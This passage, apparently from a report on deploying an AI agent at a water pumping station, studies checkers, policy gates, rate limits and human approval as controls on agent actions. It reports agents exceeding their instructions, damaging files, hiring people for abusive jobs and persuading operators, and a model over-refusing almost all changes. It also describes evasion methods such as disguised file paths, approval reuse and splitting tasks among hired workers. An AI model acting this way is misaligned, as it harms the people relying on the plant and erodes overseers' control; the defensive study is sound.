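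Only the Actor can write to the live database. When PostgresAI ran the models' earlier changes through this setup, the rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and let through 377 of the 378 that were safe or unclassified.

These are good results, but they probably overstate how well the design works. The replay used the same sample of changes that had revealed the failures, and a design can fit its own sample better than it will fit new changes. PostgresAI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells database monitoring and consulting and wants one engineer to be able to oversee 1,000 clusters with AI. If the 13 harms were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share blocked would run from about 67% to 99%. They weren't fully independent, because Fable repeated one mistake, so the uncertainty is greater than that. Nor had anyone established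 that all of the "unclassified" changes were safe.

The rehearsal caught broken queries, stalled locks and stuck replication without a language model, but some errors still passed. Grok 4.7 removed indexes, which speed up searches, because the primary server wasn't using them. A second server that answered read-only queries did need them and slowed badly, but the checks had covered only the primary. Another command locks a table while the database checks every row, which takes almost no time on a small copy but can block a large live table. GLM-5.3, reviewing as the Auditor, approved the command after it ran quickly in rehearsal. Claude Haiku 5.5 instead blocked almost everything because the measurements were noisy.

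The utility can't copy its pipes, so it would have to test a pressure change in a hydraulic simulation, which could show whether water still reaches the reservoir. But the simulation won't include a weak joint that nobody has recorded, just as the small table didn't contain the rows that made the real table slow.

### An experiment with a fixed policy gate

PostgresAI used a model as the checker. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a design in which the checker is a fixed program. A planner drafts an action on a Windows computer, and a policy gate with 17 rules allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor runs permitted actions, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The planner can submit either an ordinary command or a structured request with a listed operation, full file paths and typed values. Each approval covers the exact contents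 of the file that will run and can be used only once.

Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases, including 54 harmless tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, for example by writing a file path in an unusual way. Five of the disguised commands could not have run on any system, and the table shows how many of the other 117 got through as Jing added protections. When the gate required approval, Jing assumed the agent would approve its own request, so a real approver might have stopped more.

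| Protection | Disguised attacks permitted |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox, which limits where a program can write, caused the last drop. It is the kind of restriction the acceptance test checks for and is unrelated to separating duties. Separation alone would have let almost a third of the attacks through.

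The 7.7% figure also comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. Jing reran many of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, because the simplified model had predicted none of those five. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted workspace, on another drive, where the sandbox blocked writes but not deletions.

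For comparison, Jing asked three models to judge 150 of the cases with only a prompt that required approval for dangerous actions. They let through 94.7% of the disguised attacks and 78.1% of the openly dangerous ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval. Jing also ran each case five times with the models' randomness setting at zero, and the runs agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. A model that checks requests may therefore give a different answer when an agent resubmits a refused one. The station's checker should keep a refusal in force until the request or the evidence changes.

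The full design moderately reduced usefulness, refusing 6 of the 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox had a narrower list of permitted folders. Claude Opus 5, working from the prompt alone, failed to allow 1 of 30 harmless tasks but permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks. The two samples differed, so the comparison is rough.

Running the attacks exposed four defects that design reviews had missed. For example, in an early version, the approval covered the description of an action but not the file, so an agent could get a harmless file approved and then swap it. A later version let the agent use an approval twice. Another defect made part of the system refuse everything, which was mistaken for strictness until someone investigated. The utility should likewise test its writer by trying to misuse it, using an offline controller instead of Pump 2's.

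### When the checker isn't independent

A checker helps only to the extent that it catches the mistakes the agent actually makes. If the agent gets 10% of requests wrong and the checker misses 10% of those, 1% of all requests are wrong and approved. If the two tend to make the same mistakes and the checker misses 80%, the figure is 8%, which is little better than the 10% without a checker. The same checker might still score very well in a test on errors that the agent never makes.

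Using the same model for both jobs makes this more likely. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was in general.

Review by a different model helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also cites an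 analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The checker may not need a model if the rule is numerical. A program can compare the motor's temperature with its rated limit, and persuasive wording in a ticket won't affect the result. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a compromise for more complicated cases, in which models suggest what to check and review the evidence, but a fixed program computes the verdict.

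Even a perfect program gives the wrong answer if its evidence is wrong. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that an agent which falsifies the information it passes to a fixed policy program gets a deterministic but false verdict. The station could have this problem even if nobody is dishonest. In the June example, the asset database recommended 7 bar because the planner had copied a contractor's advice into it. A checker that consulted the same database would reach the same conclusion as the agent. The checker should instead read the pressure and temperature directly from the sensors, and take the design limits from a file that only the utility's engineers can edit. This is why the evidence field names a sensor and a time range and doesn't contain the readings.

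The text that misled the agent may also reach the checker. If the agent's reason quotes the contractor's ticket, a checker that runs on a language model can be exposed to an instruction in the ticket. Agents that can message each other may also get approvals from one another, a weakness in separated duties that Jing takes from an industry analysis. The station can avoid both problems by sending the checker only the fixed fields and giving the agent no other way to contact it. The person who approves can still read the reason, in a box marked as the agent's own words.

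An unreadable verdict should count as a refusal. In an experiment on messages between agents, *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) counted a model's unreadable verdict as no objection, because a monitor that produces no verdict raises no alarm. That is a fair way to measure a monitor, but the same rule would be dangerous for approving changes to a pump.

Using separate credentials, separate evidence and models from different companies for the agent and the checker makes their independence more plausible but doesn't prove it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that the only way to find out whether they are independent is to run both on the same set of new cases and measure how their errors overlap. The utility could do this with old maintenance faults, adding misleading tickets to some.

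### Fixing the plan before reading

Another design, plan-then-execute, limits what the agent can request by fixing the steps before the agent reads any outside material, as CaMeL does. An executor then carries them out. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend giving the executor only the tools its current step needs. An executor reading a ticket, for example, would have no tool for drafting a work order.

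A ticket can still supply a value for a planned step, such as the pressure in a setpoint request, so Del Rosario and colleagues call for further checks on data that passes between steps. If the agent finds something unexpected, such as a second pump overheating, it may need a new plan. If that plan draws on what the agent has read, outside text can influence the steps again. The change request is useful in either case, because the checker and the writer can process it without information about how the agent arrived at it.

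### Four steps to the limit

The writer accepts only setpoints from 40% to 70%, and moves the setpoint by no more than 5 points in any hour. These limits hold even if the agent follows a bad instruction to push the pressure as high as it can and the operator approves each request without reading it. The agent would need at least four permitted steps to go from 50% to 70%.

| Time | Setpoint | Pressure | What the operator can notice |
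|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 55% | 6.6 bar | A notice of the change |
| 10:00 | 60% | 7.2 bar | A second rise in a row |
| 11:00 | 65% | 7.8 bar | The high-pressure alarm, set at 7.5 bar |
| 12:00 | 70% | 8.4 bar | The alarm still sounding, and a notice that the setpoint is at its limit |

The limits leave two hours between the first change and the alarm, and another hour between the alarm and the last step. In that time, the operator can phone the planner, suspend the writer and restore 50% from the SCADA screen. The hourly limit should not apply to the operator's own controls, or lowering the pressure would take as long as raising it did. If nobody responds, the pressure stops at 8.4 bar, below the 9 bar at which the relief valve opens.

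This works only if the notices and the alarm don't depend on the agent. The writer should send the notice of each change itself, since a misled agent could tell the operator that the rise in pressure is part of a planned test. The agent must also be unable to change the alarm threshold, or it could silence the alarm before raising the pressure.

The writer should add up all movement in the past 60 minutes, in both directions and from every source of requests, so that two agents can't get 5 points each. If it instead reset its count at the start of each clock hour, an agent could move 5 points at 9:59 and another 5 at 10:01. Kodathala and colleagues use a similar running total in their design, which requires a new approval after five changes or $200 of spending within ten minutes.

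The limits give less protection when the agent lowers the pressure. From 50%, it could reach the bottom of the range, 40% or 4.8 bar, in two steps, the second an hour after the first. If that pressure is too low to lift water to the hilltop, the reservoir would start to empty, with no burst pipe to alert anyone. Engineers should therefore permit only pressures at which the station can safely run for as long as it might take someone to notice. They also need to narrow the range when conditions change, for example while a crew is repairing a main downstream. At night, when nobody is on shift, three hours of warning may be useless unless the alarm reaches someone at home.

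### Changes that can't be gradual

A restart can't be limited to a small change like a 5-point step. The pump is either off or starting, and the whole effect arrives within seconds. If the pump stopped because its motor overheated, one restart may damage the motor, and if a technician is working on the pump, one restart could injure them. A limit of two restarts an hour would reduce wear but wouldn't prevent the first restart from causing this harm.

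The writer can instead require certain conditions before it acts, for example by refusing a restart unless the motor has cooled below a set temperature, the pump has been off for ten minutes and no repair is in progress. A technician should also be able to cut the power at the pump with a switch that no software can override. The restart checks depend on the sensors and on people marking repairs correctly, so they are a weaker reason than the pressure limits for letting an agent act, and restarts should stay at level 3.

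Slowing down changes to alarm thresholds doesn't help, even though thresholds look more like setpoints in that a writer could move them one degree at a time. An operator can see rising pressure on a gauge and hear an alarm, but moving a threshold has no visible effect on the pump. If the temperature threshold rises from 80 to 95 degrees over several days, everything looks normal until the motor overheats and no alarm sounds.

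A fixed maximum for the threshold, below the motor's rated temperature, would help. So would restoring the old threshold automatically after a day unless an engineer renews the change. If both measures fail, the independent temperature switch remains the last protection.

### Undoing a change

Before each change, the writer should save the setting's previous value in a record that the agent can't edit, so that someone can restore it in seconds. That record needs testing under load. Jing's log silently lost 9.66% of entries when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did, until Jing added a lock that made them take turns.

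An undo can also cause harm. Suppose the writer raises the setpoint from 50% to 55%, the operator then lowers it to 45% because a pipe is leaking, and someone later reverses the agent's change. Restoring 50% would raise the pressure on the leak. The writer should therefore treat an undo as a new request and refuse it if the controller no longer holds the value the original change set.

The writer may send the new setpoint and lose its connection before the controller replies, leaving it unsure whether the change happened. If the request was "raise by 5 points", trying again could raise the pressure by 10 points, while repeating "set to 55%" is harmless. This is another reason for the request to contain the final value. For operations that can't be written that way, such as submitting a work order, *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) uses a key that identifies the request. If the server has already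 carried out a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of running the request again.

If the utility reinstalls last week's version of the agent, that doesn't undo the newer version's changes to work orders and setpoints. The utility has to restore that data from backups, and Zava recommends practicing recovery before it is needed. Restoring the data doesn't reverse what has already happened in the field, such as a crew driving to the wrong pump.

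Where possible, delaying a change's effect is therefore better than relying on reversing it. Zscaler's server keeps many changes pending, with no effect on the live system, until someone calls a separate activation tool. The station can similarly hold each work order for ten minutes before the maintenance team sees it. A restart can't be paused halfway, and a pressure change can be pending only until the pump begins to respond. For both, the operator's decision whether to approve is the last chance to prevent harm.

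## People as the write path

When an operator approves a restart, a pump starts because of text the agent wrote. The agent's permissions haven't changed, and an acceptance test would still show that it cannot write to the plant. The write path runs through a person, so its safety depends on whether that person would notice a bad request.

### Three ways to act through someone

| How the agent acts | What the agent can do itself | What the person can do |
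|---|---|---|
| The planner approves its work order | Fill in a request | Commit a crew's time |
| The shift operator follows its advice | Put text on a display | Use every control that the operator's login allows |
| A technician carries out a job it proposed | Describe the job | Enter the station, open cabinets and turn switches |

A human proxy is a person who carries out an action that the agent recommends but cannot perform. The operator and the technician are both proxies here. The agent's effective reach includes whatever its proxies and approvers may do. This is an upper limit because they can refuse.

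Approval gives the agent the narrowest reach of the three, if the software executes only the request the planner saw. Advice has no such limit, because a message about Pump 2 could lead the operator to change any setting on the SCADA screen. With a work order, the agent can reach further still, because it can ask a technician to turn the controller's key to Program. Nobody can turn that key remotely, and a unidirectional gateway wouldn't stop the technician from turning it.

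Official guidance does not specify what a human in the loop must know or do. Most of the evidence on how well people check an agent comes from software and medicine.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93%, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

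People can review carefully and still approve nearly every request, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, 720 of which would have interrupted the user for approval. A separate model reviewed those 720 and approved 713. If its judgments were roughly right, a careful person would also have approved about 99% of them.

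How people respond to the few dangerous requests matters most. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not why. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

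The testers had little to lose in a test environment, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product. An operator responsible for a real pump would probably do better. But the results suggest that a tired person adds little as a second check. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed.

People also avoid the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make the effect clear. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners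 said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests, sometimes because they were short of time.

### What better information changes

Some approval dialogs misdescribe the action, but even an accurate one can leave out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

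Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
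| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only reorganized it, may have had no effect, since the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and people aren't expecting a test.

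### Following advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an older review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed the bias to limited attention. People skip the check most often when they have many other things to think about, as a shift operator does during a fault.

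*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers chose the error rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product would mislead anyone.

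Language models have a similar effect. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six fictitious cases and let them consult ChatGPT if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice. That group averaged 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

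Showing people evidence selected by an AI system can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions on their own, then saw an AI system's answer to each, with its sources, and decided whether to change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistance led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

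The harm was concentrated in cases where a wrong answer looked well supported. When a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if none of the system's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. The samples are small, but the difference is large. At the pumping station, an agent that quotes a contractor's ticket to support a new alarm threshold may be more convincing than one that quotes nothing, even if the contractor was wrong.

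### Persuasion

An agent can also argue for its recommendation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser before giving a final answer. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four discussions, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

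When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn to tell the two apart, and followed the unreliable model 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. In an experiment comparing advisers, participants followed language models 83% of the time and other people 65%. Conversations with a model were also much more persuasive than a fixed message giving the answer.

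The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right when choosing between two answers, so the participants had little knowledge to rely on. A shift operator knows the station much better. But an operator may also get little feedback, because bad advice about an alarm threshold, for example, might not show its effects for months.

Other persuasion experiments are further from plant work. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) points out that many of them measure participants' reported attitudes or intentions, which may not predict what they do, and give participants no financial reason to decide well.

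Some training seems to help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had played the part of a language model being trained had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI. If an untrained person had a 50% chance of being persuaded, the training would reduce it to about 37%. The improvement is worthwhile but too small to rely on for a pump.

### Agents that commission work

An agent with a tool for hiring people can also find its own proxy. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents post jobs and pay workers through an API or an MCP server. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on February 20. About a third of them (99) came through software connections. The median pay was $25 per worker.

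One account connected through MCP posted a request for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, with the display name "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. An automated service posted seven jobs for workers to phone an organization and send structured answers to a web address, where software could process them without a person reading them.

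Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that people were directing these accounts, although some posted too quickly for ordinary manual use. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. The listings also don't show how much work took place. The jobs offered 12,049 places, and workers had filled only a few percent of them. Mehta and Deshkumar judged about one job in six to be abusive, including requests to create accounts in bulk and to impersonate someone in job interviews.

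Semafor later reported that the site had grown to more than 11,000 job ads, and that an agent helping to run a convention had paid a person to deliver beer after supplies ran low. The company's profile at the investor Y Combinator lists an AI-managed laundromat among its live experiments.

Hired workers are a weaker check than colleagues because they see only the job description and have little basis for judging its purpose. The marketplace labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software connection. An agent could also split a task into parts that each look harmless. One worker might photograph a building while another phones to ask when it closes, and neither would know about the other. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore calls for filters that consider combinations of jobs.

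An auditor should classify a hiring tool as a write, because treating it as a messaging tool would miss most of what it can do. The pumping station's agent has no hiring tool and no way to pay anyone, and the utility should keep it that way.

### Fewer requests or stricter ones

A simple calculation helps to decide how many requests to send to a person. Its numbers are illustrative:

harmful changes that pass = requests × share that are harmful × (1 − catch rate)

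If a reviewer gets 100 requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and catches 70% of the harmful ones, then 0.3 harmful changes pass each day (100 × 0.01 × 0.3), or about 110 a year.

A company could make the approval screen stricter, for example by adding a warning or requiring a typed reason. It could also ask for approval less often by removing unnecessary tools or confining routine actions to an isolated workspace. The table assumes that stricter screens raise the catch rate to 80%, and that a reviewer with only 20 requests a day catches 90%.

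| Situation | Requests reviewed per day | Catch rate | Harmful changes that pass per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Twice as many requests | 200 | 70% | 0.60 |
| Twice as many, and the reviewer tires | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Stricter screens | 100 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 80 harmless requests no longer need review | 20 | 90% | 0.10 |
| The same, but a fifth of the harmful requests also skip review | 20 | 90% | 0.28 |

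Reducing the number of requests helps most when the ones removed really are harmless. If harmful requests sometimes skip review too, the change is still an improvement as long as:

share of harmful requests still reviewed × new catch rate > old catch rate

With these numbers, asking less often beats the starting point if fewer than about 22% of harmful requests skip review, and beats stricter screens if fewer than about 11% do. An isolated workspace is a good way to remove requests because it limits the damage if the wrong ones are removed. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this approach cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%.

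Stricter screens also tend to block more harmless work. If the reviewer refuses 10% of the 99 harmless requests, it makes about 10 mistaken refusals a day, compared with 0.7 correct ones. Staff who see that ratio may well ask for looser rules.

How much asking less often helps depends on how much more careful the reviewer becomes. Suppose a reviewer caught 17% of harmful requests in the first half of the day and 5% in the second, roughly like Anthropic's testers. If harmful requests were spread evenly through the day, 89% would get through. Halving the total number of requests without removing any harmful ones would reduce that only to 83%. A reviewer this weak needs better information or an automated check much more than a shorter queue.

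In one experiment, people who received fewer approval requests blocked less overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They then received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

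The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything. Yan's data don't explain the difference, and the groups weren't fully randomized because Yan recruited some later participants only for the group with rules. Still, a company that reduces the number of requests should measure the new catch rate instead of assuming it rose.

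### What people add

People know things that nobody has recorded. A shift operator might know that a crew has just started work downstream before it appears in any ticket. When Anthropic classified 500,000 user interruptions of its coding agent, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

People also know what they agreed to. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to exceed its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asked the agent to "clean up" some work can say at once whether that included deleting it. Anthropic says its automated reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, which would include a water supply.

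A person can refuse for a reason that no rule anticipated. The writer at the pumping station will apply any approved setpoint that meets its conditions, but an operator who thinks something about the request seems wrong can phone the planner instead. People do refuse when they care about the decision. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflected preferences about the work rather than safety concerns, but they show that the same users don't approve everything automatically.

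Someone also has to answer for what happens. An operator who signs for a restart has reasons to be careful that a model doesn't have, such as their own job and the safety of a colleague beside the pump. Those reasons help only if the operator has the information and time to refuse, since otherwise the signature mainly determines whom the utility blames.

### An independent check at the pumping station

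Suppose Pump 2 stops again at 3 a.m. The agent has read the contractor's ticket and sends the shift operator this message: "The temperature alarm on Pump 2 is too sensitive for the pump's new bearing. Raise the threshold from 80 to 95 degrees to avoid further false alarms."

The message is clear, plausible and possibly correct, but it doesn't mention the contractor, and it describes the alarms as false without evidence. The agent is allowed to send messages without approval, so nobody has checked this one. Five conditions would make the operator's check more independent of the agent.

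The operator should get the motor's temperature from the SCADA screen and its rated limit from the engineers' file, not from the agent. Ideally, they would form their own diagnosis of the pump before opening the agent's recommendation, as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did before seeing the AI's answer. The utility has to make this easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A faulty sensor could still mislead both the agent and the operator, as false readings misled the operators in the Stuxnet attack. A technician should therefore measure the temperature separately before anyone restarts an overheated pump.

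A better message would tell the operator where the number came from and offer an alternative: "A contractor's ticket recommends raising Pump 2's alarm threshold from 80 to 95 degrees. The stored manual does not mention this change. The alternative is to keep the threshold at 80 degrees and have a technician inspect the bearing." The reason should point to something the operator can check, because a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. The planner or an engineer should answer any questions the operator has, since a conversation with the agent may only make its case more persuasive.

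If nobody responds to an agent's recommendation, nothing should change. A change to an alarm threshold can wait until morning, and the utility could hold all such recommendations for the handover between shifts, which would also reduce interruptions at night. A restart may be urgent if the reservoir is running low. The deadline should then depend on the reservoir's level and the current demand, which the operator can see, and not on the word "urgent" in the agent's message.

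Some irreversible steps should require approval from two people. If each person catches 70% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%. If the second person just agrees with the first, they still miss 30%, so each should decide before seeing the other's answer. A second person is expensive at night, so the utility should reserve this for steps such as restarting a pump after an overheating alarm.

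**Authority limited to the task.** The operator's login should not allow edits to alarm thresholds. The agent's message could then, at most, lead the operator to call the engineer who can edit them. Work orders should also specify what they cover, so that a technician sent to inspect a bearing has no instruction to turn the controller's key. This condition can't remove every risk, because the operator needs broad control of the pumps in an emergency. For routine changes that the agent proposes, the operator could use a separate form that accepts only Pump 2 and a setpoint from 40% to 70%.

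The utility can test how well these conditions work by running simulator drills that mix sound recommendations with deliberately wrong ones, then telling operators which were which. That would give operators the feedback that participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed, and give the utility a catch rate for its own staff. If operators catch only two in ten wrong recommendations, the utility should treat the agent as having most of the operator's access, whatever its permissions allow.
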